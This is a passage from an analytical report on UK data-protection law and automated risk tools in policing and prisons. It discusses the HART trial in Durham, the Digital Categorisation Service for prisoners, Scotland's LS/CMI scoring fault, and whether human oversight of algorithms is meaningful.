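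The ICO also did not write the draft for police work. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) limits the draft to the UK GDPR and refers organisations covered by Part 3 to a separate guide. That guide's page, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still sets out the old bar but carries a notice that it is under review. Its standard for human intervention is similar to the draft's. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must analyse it carefully and consider all the available data, and a "token review" is not enough.

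The ICO knows about the gap. In a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), it rejected the option of updating only the UK GDPR guidance, partly because people affected by law enforcement would have less protection. It chose to update both sets of guidance, with a public consultation on the general guidance and a smaller, targeted one on the Part 3 guidance. Meanwhile, its page for law enforcement agencies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, revised June 2026), refers them to the general draft.

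The draft's explanation of "meaningful" should carry over well to the police, because Parliament used the same definition in both regimes, including the instruction about profiling, and a court would need a good reason to read the words differently. The draft is a poor guide to where the regimes differ, namely on which effects count, when police may use sensitive data and when they may withhold the safeguards. The statutory code will not be binding, but it should provide some of the missing guidance. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising official correspondence from April, reports that the code will cover the 2018 Act apart from the intelligence services, which means it will include Part 3.

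### An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds

Suppose software recommends which suspects should get a place on a diversion programme. A custody officer receives 40 recommendations in a week and approves each one about five seconds after opening it. She has the authority to reject a recommendation and has attended the training.

The officer meets the formal criteria but almost certainly not the ones about conduct, since nobody can assess a suspect's circumstances in five seconds. The ICO's closest example is a hiring manager who glances at candidates with a "red" score before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and classes the rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records similar earlier advice that reviewers should not "routinely"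 apply a system's recommendation.

Quick decisions and constant agreement with a tool suggest that an officer's involvement is not meaningful, but they don't prove it. An officer who read the file beforehand might need only a few seconds to confirm an obvious result, and someone who always agrees with a very accurate tool could still be exercising good judgement. But Durham officers often disagreed with HART, so an officer who never disagrees with a similar tool is probably not forming her own view.

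Before February 2026, the force would have acted unlawfully unless a law authorised the automation. Now it may automate the refusals, but it must provide safeguards for the suspects it refuses. A force that believed a person was making the decisions would probably not have provided any, and so would be in breach without realising it. If the software also used sensitive data, such as a record of mental illness, the refusals would be unlawful without consent or legal authority.

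A suspect would struggle to prove any of this without records showing how long the officer spent on each case. The 2025 Act has reduced the paper trail by no longer requiring police to log why staff looked at a record.

### A ranked list of 1,000 people

In a second force, software ranks 1,000 people by risk, and staff review only the top 50. The other 950 may have had an automated decision made about them, depending on what the list is for.

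If officers use it to choose whom to visit and warn about burglary, the 950 are left alone. That is not an adverse effect, so the safeguards do not apply to them. The top 50 may be adversely affected, but a person has considered each of their cases. The reviewers' involvement is probably meaningful if they look at more than the rank and sometimes remove a name.

The result changes if the list decides who gets something valuable, such as a place on a rehabilitation course that could help a prisoner at a parole hearing. In that case, 950 people miss out without anyone looking at their files. In its recruitment report, the ICO says human involvement must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly". Spot-checking 20 of the 950 files would help only those 20 people.

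The ICO accepts that software sometimes just applies a human rule, as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card that the owner has decided not to take. It contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses someone's history and decides whether they may rent. The ranked list is much more like the lettings platform, because the software chose which people to include. This weakens any argument by the force that a person made the decision by choosing the cut-off of 50.

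A better defence is that missing one round is only a delay. If staff take the next 50 names the following month, the people lower down may not have had a decision yet. That argument gets weaker the longer those people wait, and it fails for a prisoner whose hearing comes before his turn.

For some lists, the person harmed by a mistake may have no rights under these rules. Suppose the 1,000 people are domestic abuse suspects, and the most dangerous man on the list ranks 400th. He has no reason to challenge his ranking. His partner does, but section 50C probably gives her no notice and no right to a review, because the decision is about him. Staff who check only the top 50 can correct false positives but will never see this false negative.

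### A judge who does not know how the score works

A judge is sentencing a man for wounding. The probation report gives him a serious-reoffending score of 3.4%, which puts him in the high band. The judge does not know which facts the software used or how heavily it weighted them. She reads the rest of the report, hears from the defence and passes a prison sentence.

Taken literally, the training criterion counts against her, since it includes understanding the system's logic. The other criteria favour finding meaningful involvement. She has complete authority over the sentence and considers much information the software did not have, including the facts of the offence and what the man's lawyer said about him. The ICO presents its criteria as things people should do, and the Act does not make failing one of them decisive. A court would most likely hold that she made the decision herself.

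Knowing how rare serious reoffending is, even in the high band, may help a judge more than knowing the weights in the formula. A judge who took "high" to mean "probable" would be relying on a misunderstanding, even if she knew the whole formula.

The judge's involvement would seem much less meaningful if the hearing lasted ten minutes and her only stated reason for prison was the risk band. The statutory instruction to consider the extent of profiling would then be important. The sentence would still be hard to call solely automated, because a judge hears from both sides in public and the defendant can appeal.

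This man therefore probably falls into the disclosure gap that Ellen Lefley described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Section 50C gives him no right to learn which facts raised his score, even though the score may have lengthened his sentence. The legal test identifies decisions in which no person took a real part, but does little about people who take part without understanding the tool.

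### The case for the looser rule, and the reply

The government's summary of the Act lists its aims as simpler rules, more innovation and help for law enforcement agencies in tackling crime. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, adds that automation lets organisations decide faster and more consistently, particularly when they handle large volumes of data. The argument has some force for routine decisions that are easy to reverse. Making an officer click "approve" on thousands of them wastes time and may produce the rubber-stamping described above. It is arguably more honest to admit that software made the decision and give people a way to object.

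There is less evidence that the police needed the change. According to the ICO's older guide, law enforcement rarely uses solely automated decisions with adverse results. The old bar also had an exception under which ministers could ask Parliament to authorise automating a particular kind of decision, and members could debate that use before it began. The 2025 Act removes that step for decisions that do not involve sensitive data.

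According to Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law*, civil society groups also argued that the changes would diminish the right not to be subject to automated decisions and give ministers "extensive" power to legislate with little scrutiny. The second complaint matters here because Section 50D lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that specified cases do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require a proper review of every file, or to declare that a five-second approval is enough. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations but normally could not amend them.

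Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the UK GDPR reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The same description largely fits Part 3. Unlike a prohibition, a right of challenge helps only people who find out about a decision, understand it and have the energy to object. The ICO points out in its impact assessment that people often cannot avoid automated decisions by public bodies, since they have no other provider to turn to. This is especially true of people in police custody.

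He would also need somebody to enforce his rights if the police ignored him. The ICO can investigate, and the 2025 Act gave it new powers to compel witnesses and demand reports. But Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the regulator faces a threat of legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of data protection complaints. The accusation is not specific to policing or automated decisions. If it is true, though, the critics have the stronger argument for now, because much of the protection that the old bar gave automatically now depends on complaints.

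## Whether people or tools predict better

A decision can pass the legal test for meaningful human involvement and still be wrong. In UK policing, the most direct evidence on whether a person improves on a tool's forecasts comes from Durham, where custody officers and HART made separate forecasts about the same people.

### The Durham trial

The trial covered people who entered police custody in County Durham and Darlington between September 2016 and October 2017. The officer and the HART model each rated a suspect's risk of offending over the next two years as high (likely to commit a serious offence, such as robbery or a sexual offence), moderate (likely to commit only less serious offences) or low (unlikely to offend). Geoffrey Barnes, who had developed HART with the force, then checked who returned to custody in that time. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*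 (Thompson, 2022) reported Barnes's preliminary results.

| What the press reported | HART | Custody officers |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were right | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Low-risk forecasts that were right | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Success on serious reoffending | 89.8% | 81.2% |

Barnes was due to publish a full report, but none seems to have appeared. *Evidence Based Policing in Durham* (Routledge, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) presented live results at a conference in July 2018, more than a year before the follow-up period ended. The main public record of the final comparison is therefore two news articles. *AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022) used almost the same words as Thompson's article from the same day, so both probably relied on a press release from the force.

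Someone guessing evenly among the three forecast categories would be right a third of the time, so HART's overall accuracy of 53.8% was better than chance. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, calls that figure no better than flipping a coin, but that comparison would only suit a forecast with two categories. A tougher comparison is with calling every suspect moderate. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic forecasting of offender dangerousness for police custody officers*, found that 48.4% of Durham custody cases from 2013 turned out to be moderate. If the proportion was similar in the trial, HART beat this strategy by about five percentage points and the officers beat it by about four.

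That is a small margin for a machine-learning model or an experienced sergeant. But overall accuracy is a crude measure. Rating everyone as moderate risk would never identify a dangerous person or a harmless one, and HART's deliberate caution lowered its accuracy somewhat.

HART's clearest advantage was in its low-risk forecasts. About 21% of the people it rated low risk returned to custody, compared with about 34% of those whom officers rated low risk. Both did much better than chance, since only about 40% of the 2013 cases led to no new offence.

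The figures for serious reoffending are harder to interpret. According to Thompson, 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence "had been at high risk" in HART's forecasts, and the equivalent figure for officers was 81.2%. Read literally, the second figure means officers had rated four-fifths of the people who later committed serious offences as high risk. But in the first weeks of the trial they gave that rating to only 6.4% of suspects, while 11.9% of the 2013 cases led to a serious offence. At those rates, officers could have identified at most 54% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, even if every high rating had been correct. HART identified 53% in the 2013 records.

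Two other measures fit the press release's numbers better. The numbers may be the share of serious reoffenders whom the forecaster had *not* rated low, which was about 94% for HART in 2013. Or they may be the share of people rated high who committed any new offence, which was about 88%. Barnes had used "accuracy" loosely before. He told the University of Cambridge that HART was "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error", which matches Urwin's finding that about 2% of people rated low went on to commit a serious offence. HART did better than the officers on any of these readings, but the figures are not good evidence that either could identify most of the dangerous suspects.

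Neither article gives the number of people in the trial, so readers cannot tell whether the overall gap of 1.6 percentage points is due to chance. Among 888 people, the size of Urwin's early sample, the gap would be about 14 forecasts. Barnes also helped build the tool he was evaluating. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2013 analysis in which tool designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent researchers did. Barnes's figures may still be right, but an independent team should have checked them.

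Another problem is that the trial judged forecasts by whether people returned to custody, which does not always end in a conviction. Urwin examined three people from 2013 whom HART would have rated low and who were later arrested for serious offences. These ratings counted as HART's worst kind of mistake, but the cases against two of the people, both involving alleged sexual offences, ended in no further action, and a court acquitted the third of arson and grievous bodily harm.

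Barnes said that human decision-making was "clearly worth listening to", and that HART should support officers and challenge them when they disagreed with it. He also valued HART's consistency, since it applied the same rules to everyone while each officer develops their own. Consistency is fairer to two similar suspects who arrive on different shifts, but it also means that a flaw in the model affects every suspect of a certain type, not only those handled by one sergeant with a bad habit.

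### What officers forecast on their own

Urwin's thesis examines the officers' forecasts more closely. For seven weeks from 20 September 2016, officers used the custody computer to record whether they expected the suspect to be arrested again in the Durham area within two years, and whether any of the new offences would be serious. They did this without seeing HART's forecast. Officers completed about 80% of the forecasts they should have made, and Urwin left out children because of other research in the force. The table shows the results for the remaining 888 cases.

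| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART: high | 1.6% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| HART: moderate | 3.5% | 39.9% | 13.3% | 56.6% |
| HART: low | 1.4% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 28.3% |
| Total | 6.4% | 63.5% | 30.1% | 100% |

Officers' ratings matched HART's in 56% of cases, close to the rate that Oswald and colleagues reported. But both rated so many people "moderate" that the ratings would have matched in about 45% of cases even if they had been unrelated. They matched least often on who was "high" risk. HART gave that rating to 134 people and officers gave it to 57, but only 14 people received it from both.

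Urwin suspects that officers chose "moderate" to avoid being badly wrong in either direction. Officers may also have had little chance to learn how to predict reoffending. Urwin cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert intuition should be trusted only where the expert has been able to learn the regularities of the environment. A custody sergeant who releases someone rarely hears what that person did over the next two years, unless they return to custody. Lawrence Sherman, a criminologist who worked on HART's development at the University of Cambridge, similarly argued that any one officer meets too few dangerous people to learn to recognise them.

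These are good reasons to expect a tool to do better on serious offences, but Urwin could not test this without outcomes for the 888 cases.

### Why Durham stopped using HART

Durham police said they withdrew HART because of "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" so that it met ethical and legal requirements. Thompson and Fair Trials both report this explanation, which did not blame HART's accuracy. Fair Trials pointed out the irony that police usually adopt such systems to save resources.

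Thompson dates HART's withdrawal to September 2020, after the research project had finished. Fair Trials, relying on figures it obtained under freedom of information law, says the police used HART until 2021. Kent and colleagues also give 2021, but they cite Fair Trials for the force's explanation, so their date may not be independent. September 2020 is the better estimate because it is more precise and probably came from the force itself.

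HART's need for constant updating was a weakness compared with human judgement. Barnes told the University of Cambridge that a person might adapt at once to a change such as a new priority for hate crime, while a model needs newer data. HART's estimated accuracy fell from 68.5% on the 2008–2012 records used to build it to 62.8% on the 2013 records and 53.8% in the trial. Some decline is normal when a model is used on new cases, but Urwin also found that violent and sexual offences made up a growing share of recorded crime from 2013. She suggested that the force consider how often to rebuild the model and what this would cost.

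HART had assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once, by the time the force withdrew it. Fair Trials counts 3,292 high ratings, about 15% of all ratings. A high rating made a suspect ineligible for Checkpoint, the force's diversion programme. In the 2013 test, only about a third of people with a high rating went on to commit a serious offence, and 12% committed no new offence. If the same rates applied in live use, about 2,200 of the high ratings were too high, including about 400 for people who did not reoffend. Not all of these affected a decision, because HART's forecasts were at first hidden from officers. Durham police have not released figures on how many people they charged or diverted after an assessment.

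### Evidence from other settings

Research beyond Durham mostly favours tools. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, meaning an assessor's opinion formed without a fixed method. The studies included 45,673 judgements of risk and yielded 169 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of how well a method predicted. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did. This held across populations and settings, and after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies.

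Two older analyses, summarised by Palo Alto University, estimate the size of the advantage. One, from 2000, combined 136 studies from many fields and found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate than expert judgement. The other, from 2006, covered 67 studies and put the advantage at 13% overall and 17% for violence and crime. Urwin adds that experts beat the statistical method in just eight of the studies in the 2000 analysis, generally because they had more information.

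The average performance of dozens of tools does not show how well any one of them performs. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, found that some newer, larger tools performed better, but concluded that the evidence did not support routine use of most existing tools at that stage. A police force therefore cannot justify buying a particular product just because tools in general beat unaided opinion.

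The comparison with unstructured judgement also leaves out much of what British staff do, such as setting RoSH levels with the help of actuarial scores and a list of risk factors. Palo Alto University reports that in a 2008 survey of 113 studies, structured professional judgement predicted about as well as actuarial scores. The gain over unstructured judgement therefore seems to come at least partly from making assessors consider the right facts, which an agency can do without using a formula to set the rating.

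### The DASH checklist

Structured assessments do not always predict well, however. Many UK police officers dealing with domestic abuse use the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) checklist to talk to the victim about known risk factors. The officer then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. A high grade leads to a Multi-Agency Risk Assessment Conference, where local services plan how to protect the victim. According to Kent and colleagues, victims with a lower grade typically get little or no specialist follow-up.

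The designers of DASH meant it to guide a conversation, not to forecast. But Kent and colleagues argue that the grade works as a prediction in practice, because it determines who gets help to prevent future harm. They cite a 2019 study by Turner and colleagues in which officers' DASH-based predictions were little better than chance.

That result suggests that a human decision is not a safeguard in itself, because the officer, not software, chooses the grade. However, if a high grade brings help that stops the abuse, a correct grade looks like a false alarm. This cannot explain the opposite mistake, in which a victim with a standard grade gets little help and is attacked again.

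The fault could lie with the questions, how officers ask them, or how they turn the answers into a grade. *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, a 2023 study in England and Wales, points out that researchers have concentrated on whether such checklists predict repeat abuse and paid relatively little attention to how officers use them. In June 2026, seven years after Turner's study, Kent and colleagues still described DASH as widely used.

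### Being right where the tool is wrong

The nearly equal averages for officers and HART in Durham do not show that it makes little difference who decides, or that the two would do better together. A person adds protection only by being right when the tool is wrong, and two pairs of forecasters with identical averages can differ greatly in how often that happens.

In the invented example below, two police forces each compare 100 forecasts. In both, the tool is right 54 times and the officers 52 times.

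| | Force A: officer right | Force A: officer wrong | Force B: officer right | Force B: officer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 50 | 4 | 30 | 24 |
| Tool wrong | 2 | 44 | 22 | 24 |

In Force A, officers and the tool make nearly all the same mistakes. Even if officers always knew whether to trust the tool or themselves, the number of correct forecasts would rise only from 54 to 56. In Force B, officers are right about 22 of the 46 people the tool gets wrong, so always choosing the right forecast would raise the number from 54 to 76.

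Real officers do not know which 22 cases those are. If they always followed their own opinion, the total would be 52 in either force, slightly worse than the tool alone. To do better than the tool, they need to choose when to overrule it. Suppose officers in Force B reject its forecast in 15 cases and are right in ten and wrong in five. The total then rises to 59.

No UK study appears to have published a table like this with real outcomes. Barnes must have had the data for one, because he knew both forecasts and what each suspect did next. Urwin's table shows where officers and HART disagreed, and the press articles report how often each was right, but neither source shows who was right when they disagreed. Together they set only a rough upper limit on how often officers were right and HART was wrong. If the two disagreed about 44 people in every 100 throughout the trial, at most one of them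 can have been right about each. Because HART was right slightly more often overall, the limit is about 21 cases in 100, and the true number could be much lower.

Officers had access to facts that HART lacked. Urwin examined nine people from the 2013 records, three chosen deliberately and six at random. HART had wrongly rated three of the nine as low risk, and for two of those three, police databases held further information, such as warnings about violence or mental health. In one of these two cases, the vote among HART's 509 decision trees was very close, with 198 for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. An officer who knew both the extra facts and how close the vote was would have had good reason to review the rating.

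But the databases also held extra criminal history or warnings about two of the three people whom HART had wrongly rated high risk. An officer who read those entries would probably have felt more confident in the wrong rating. Nine cases are too few to show which effect is more common, but they show that extra information can make a forecast worse as well as better.

Comparing separate forecasts also cannot show how seeing the tool's forecast affects an officer's decision. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that Durham police planned to test this by showing officers HART's forecasts in a random selection of cases, so that researchers could compare the results with cases in which officers decided alone. That experiment would have tested the official claim about human judgement much more directly than comparing officers' forecasts with the tool's. If it went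 ahead, neither the force nor Barnes seems to have published the results.

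## What staff do when they disagree with the score

Staff who see a tool's output before they decide can make two opposite mistakes. They may accept the output without checking it properly, which is automation bias, or change it without a good reason, which is an unjustified override. If a probation officer raises a man's rating because he threatened his sister that morning, the override is justified even if he never harms anyone. An officer who accepts a wrong score after careful checks has not shown automation bias.

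### What pushes staff in each direction

Workload favours accepting the score, because agreeing with a tool may take one click, while disagreeing takes some investigation and often a written explanation. In the opinion piece *Prison Categorisation Policy in the United Kingdom*, Thomas, who is serving a life sentence, and Glazzard argue that the rules on security categories give prison staff an unmanageable amount of work. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), which runs an advice service for prisoners, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff copy and paste inaccurate information from one OASys report to the next. This makes the original mistake hard to trace.

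Fear of blame for missing a dangerous person may lead staff to raise low ratings without good reason and to leave high ratings alone even when they have doubts.

Poorly trained staff who don't know what a score includes may defer to it, or may count a fact twice by adding it to a score that already includes it. Kent and colleagues add that agencies often use tools where few staff, if any, have the technical skill to notice that a model has stopped working properly.

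People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Durham trial could not test for this, because officers did not see HART's forecasts before recording their own.

### How the Digital Categorisation Service suggests a category

Prison staff in England and Wales record security categories in an online system called the Digital Categorisation Service (DCS). For adult men, the categories run from A, for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous, to D, for those suitable for open prisons, which have minimal physical security. Prisoners in higher categories have fewer opportunities to develop skills and prepare for release.

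A separate process identifies Category A prisoners. For most others, a prison offender manager, the member of staff responsible for assessing the prisoner's risk, completes the first assessment within ten working days of sentencing. The DCS collects risk information from other records and suggests a category. HMPPS's *Security Categorisation Policy Framework* (2025) describes this suggestion as "a starting point", which staff must review and change where appropriate. The policy mentions a suggested category only for the first assessment, when staff may know little about the prisoner. At later reviews, staff can consider his behaviour in custody, and they must also refer to his OASys assessment.

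An earlier edition of HMPPS's *Security Categorisation Policy Framework* (2021) required a more senior manager to approve the offender manager's recommendation or send it back, with reasons recorded in the DCS. A second person can catch a careless decision, but will probably see the same suggestion and records. The 2021 edition also reported that staff found the system saved time because it filled in parts of the form. Whether that helps depends on whether staff use the time to examine difficult cases or simply to complete more forms.

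The 2025 policy's section on avoiding bias warns staff about tiredness, distraction and emotion, and asks them to look for evidence against their own view. This is good advice for staff who already have a view, but the section does not ask them to form one before they see the system's suggested category, so the suggestion may anchor their judgement before they look for counter-evidence.

A prisoner who thinks his category is wrong can ask for a copy of the assessment and complain, normally within 28 days. Staff can withhold sensitive intelligence, but if it was critical to the decision, they must summarise it in enough detail for him to respond. He may struggle to get legal help. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Prisoner risk algorithm could program in racism*, the solicitor Simon Creighton said that cuts to legal aid had "effectively removed legal oversight" from categorisation,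 and that lawyers now challenged only a tiny minority of decisions.

### How often staff rejected its suggestions

The Ministry of Justice first tried the system on 269 prisoners and completed an evaluation in August 2018. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism obtained the evaluation under freedom of information law, with some numbers redacted. According to the evaluation, staff rejected the suggested category in 20 cases because of other evidence. If all 20 were among the 269 prisoners, staff rejected about 7% of suggestions. In its article, the Bureau does not confirm that they were, or say whether staff moved the 20 people to a higher or lower category.

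A 7% rejection rate could mean that the system was nearly always right or that staff missed most of its mistakes. Suppose it had suggested the wrong category for 60 prisoners and staff had corrected 20 of them. The rejection rate would still be 7%, but staff would have missed two-thirds of the mistakes. The Ministry could have checked by asking a second group of staff to categorise the same prisoners without seeing the suggestions.

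The system made at least one type of mistake. It moved some prisoners up to Category C, which means a closed prison, when they could have been managed in open prisons. The Ministry decided this was unnecessary and planned to change it in the next version. The Bureau does not report whether staff had already corrected any of these cases, so it is unclear whether the safeguard worked or the evaluators found the problem themselves.

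The evaluation also compared ethnic groups. The table shows the Bureau's analysis of how many people went into a higher category under the new system.

| | Prisoners | Category raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Asian or minority ethnic | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| White | 230 | 16 | 7% |

If the rate for white prisoners had applied to both groups, about two of the 32 minority ethnic prisoners would have moved up instead of five. If the 21 increases had fallen at random among these 262 prisoners, the minority ethnic group would have received at least five about one time in ten. The figures justify further investigation, but they are only weak evidence of discrimination and are even weaker as evidence that there was none. The Ministry nevertheless concluded that there was "no evidence of discrimination". When the Bureau challenged this, the Ministry admitted that the sample was too small to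 judge.

The Ministry's own evaluation had identified a way the DCS could treat prisoners unfairly. The system draws on intelligence reports, and existing racial bias could lead staff to file more of them about minority ethnic prisoners. The system could then suggest higher categories for those prisoners. Patrick Williams, a criminologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the Bureau that the tool would bring police intelligence into prisons and might make minority ethnic people look riskier to staff.

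Staff would find bias in intelligence reports harder to correct than an ordinary mistake. An offender manager who knows that a prisoner has left a gang has a clear reason to reject a category based on his membership. But if the category rests on several intelligence reports, she may have no way of knowing whether someone filed them because of what he did or because of who he is. If she reads the reports and agrees with the suggested category, she has only checked it against the same information it was based on, which may be biased.

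Officials have said little about how the system performed afterwards. According to the think tank the Police Foundation, the Ministry suggested at the launch that the pilot had led to the transfer of 12 prolific criminals and disrupted their control over criminal networks in prison. That would be a benefit, but it does not show how well the system categorised everyone else.

### Why "no worse than before" is a weak test

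In 2019, the prison service examined the same issue more closely in an equality analysis for its new categorisation policy. Black, Asian, minority ethnic and Muslim men are over-represented in prison, and even more so in the higher security categories. The Prison Reform Trust, which praises the analysis as careful and detailed, says this imbalance had grown slightly. After allowing for factors such as the location of the pilot prisons, the analysis found that the DCS did not appear to have caused the increase, but the DCS had not reduced the imbalance either.

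The Trust says the analysis did not answer the larger question of why minority ethnic and Muslim prisoners seem to do worse, both at the first categorisation and in the rarer cases when staff later move someone to a higher category. It suspects the cause may lie in earlier decisions and in intelligence that prisoners cannot effectively challenge.

Zilka and colleagues, whom the Trust quotes, criticise the usual practice of asking only whether a tool has made unequal outcomes worse. To take an invented example, suppose 100 Muslim prisoners and 100 others pose the same risks. Before a tool is introduced, staff put 30 of the Muslim prisoners and 20 of the others in Category B, which has more security than Category C. If the numbers are the same afterwards, the tool has not made the inequality worse, but ten more Muslim prisoners than others are still in Category B for no good reason. A tool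 that relies on the same intelligence as staff did before could easily produce this result.

Final categories also combine the tool's suggestions with the changes staff make. In the example, the tool might have suggested Category B for 35 Muslim prisoners, and staff moved five of them down. Or it might have suggested Category B for 25, and staff moved five more up. Either way, 30 Muslim prisoners end up in Category B, but staff reduced the unfairness in the first case and caused half of it in the second. To tell which happened, the prison service would need to compare suggested and final categories for each group.

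A finding that a new system is "no worse than before" is still useful to a governor choosing between it and the old one, since prisons have to categorise people somehow, but it can't show that either system is fair. An unequal outcome doesn't prove bias on its own either, because groups may differ in offences, sentence lengths and other relevant facts.

The Bureau does not break down the 20 rejected suggestions by ethnicity. Evidence from the United States suggests that the Ministry should do so. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the state recommended a default decision for each risk level. Judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants. Overrides can therefore add unfairness that was not in the recommendation. British prison staff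 may behave differently, but only data on their overrides could show whether they do.

HMPPS makes the head of offender management in each prison responsible for collecting and analysing data on protected characteristics, such as race and religion. The Prison Reform Trust points out that policy does not explain how local managers should get the skills for this, and that some prisons will have too few cases to draw conclusions. National figures would include enough cases.

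### The fault in Scotland's risk system

There is a rare record from Scotland of what happened when a tool's output was plainly wrong. Social workers and prison staff there use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a scored assessment that informs decisions about sentencing, rehabilitation programmes and release. Software adds up the score and converts it into one of five levels, from very low to very high, but staff can override the level.

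In January 2022, a user called the helpdesk about a single case. A freedom of information request in the Scottish Government's *SPS correspondence* (2022) attributes this first report to prison service staff. About a month later, investigators realised that other users had the same problem. In some cases, the software did not update a person's level after first calculating it. If a social worker later recorded that a man had started drinking heavily again, his score could rise while his level stayed the same.

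As justice secretary, Brown told the Scottish Parliament in *Justice system approach to risk assessment* (2022) that the score and level did not match in 1,317 of the system's 103,394 assessments. Of the mismatches, 285 related to open cases and 1,032 to closed ones. The affected closed cases might date back to 2012, according to a letter in the Scottish Parliament Criminal Justice Committee's *Risk management in the justice system* (2022).

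Brown reported that social workers had applied an override in 537 of the 1,032 closed cases, and cited this as an example of professional judgement. The figure does not show that staff caught about half of the errors, because an override can itself create a mismatch between score and level. If a man's score puts him at medium and his social worker changes the level to high, the two will differ even though the software is working correctly.

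Brown acknowledged that someone would have to check each of the 537 cases, and the results confirmed the problem with the figure. In a September letter, included in the Scottish Parliament Criminal Justice Committee's *Recent correspondence* (2022), he wrote that overrides explained a substantial number of the mismatches. In those cases there was no fault for staff to catch.

The same letter suggests that the fault affected relatively few decisions. Reviewers provisionally found that staff had used a wrong level in a later decision in only 4% of the closed cases, or about 41 if the percentage refers to all 1,032. Social workers had also checked 16,144 open cases by early September and found 179 wrong levels. In another 187 instances, the software had made a separate error in scoring alcohol or drug use. The social workers reported no danger to the public.

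But a wrong rating can cause harms other than danger to the public. Early evidence suggested that the alcohol and drug error usually made people look riskier than they were. A prisoner who lost a chance of release because of it would not count as a public protection problem. When asked how many prisoners had been rated too high and how many too low, the Scottish Government replied in *Scoring error in the LS/CMI system* (2022) that the Risk Management Authority, the public body leading the review, would consider this later.

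The case partly supports the official faith in human judgement, since a person reported the fault. However, if the fault dates back to 2012, it took about ten years for a report to lead to a wider investigation. Some staff may have seen a wrong level and overridden it, which would have corrected their own case but left the fault in place. The government told staff to use a form of override as a temporary solution. Investigators found the alcohol and drug error while looking through old change logs and helpdesk calls, so someone may have given an earlier warning without anyone recognising how serious it was.

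Staff went back to paper assessments in March 2022 and were still using them a year later. In the Scottish Government's *Disclosure of Leidos Report* (2024), officials refused to publish a contractor's account of the defects. They feared that people could use it to manipulate their scores, and that it could cause distress and speculation among people who had been assessed. The first concern is reasonable for details of how the scoring works, but the second is harder to accept because someone whose rating may have been wrong has good reason to speculate about it.

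### Whether overrides make predictions better

Psychologists often discuss overrides using an example from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared formulas with expert judgement. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. Meehl worried that people also overrule formulas for much less decisive reasons.

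Canadian researchers have studied how staff overrides affect the accuracy of the LS/CMI, the instrument Scotland uses. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined people under correctional supervision in Quebec and found that overrides made the risk levels less accurate at predicting reoffending. An earlier Ontario study by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) also found that overrides reduced accuracy. Staff there mostly used them to raise the risk level, especially for people convicted of sexual offences.

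These results fit the theory that staff are afraid of missing a dangerous person. They are also a warning for Scotland, where officials describe overrides as routine. But a rating can reflect more than the likelihood of reoffending. A social worker may raise a man's level because a new offence, though unlikely, would be very serious. That could be a sensible reason for closer supervision, but it would make the levels look less accurate in a study of reoffending. Supervision can also prevent the offence that would have proved the social worker right. The Canadian evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that overrides improve predictions, but weaker evidence that staff should never make them.

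Some systems produce no overrides to count. One is the Active Risk Management System (ARMS), which police forces throughout England and Wales use for people convicted of sexual offences. An officer works through a fixed set of factors that raise or lower risk, then decides how much priority to give the case. According to Kent and colleagues, ARMS does not calculate its own risk score, but when police use it, they include a score from an actuarial tool called Risk Matrix 2000.

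An officer who thinks the Risk Matrix score is too high can give it less weight when setting the priority. This lets officers consider recent changes without presenting them as exceptions to a formula. It also makes their disagreements hard to study, because two officers could choose the same priority even if one followed the score and the other ignored it. A force that wanted to know whether its officers improved on the score would have to compare both the scores and the priorities with later offences.

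### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do more harm than good. He argues that people are generally unable to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. In his view, the policies therefore offer false reassurance, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, and shift responsibility from the people who chose a tool to the front-line staff who use it.

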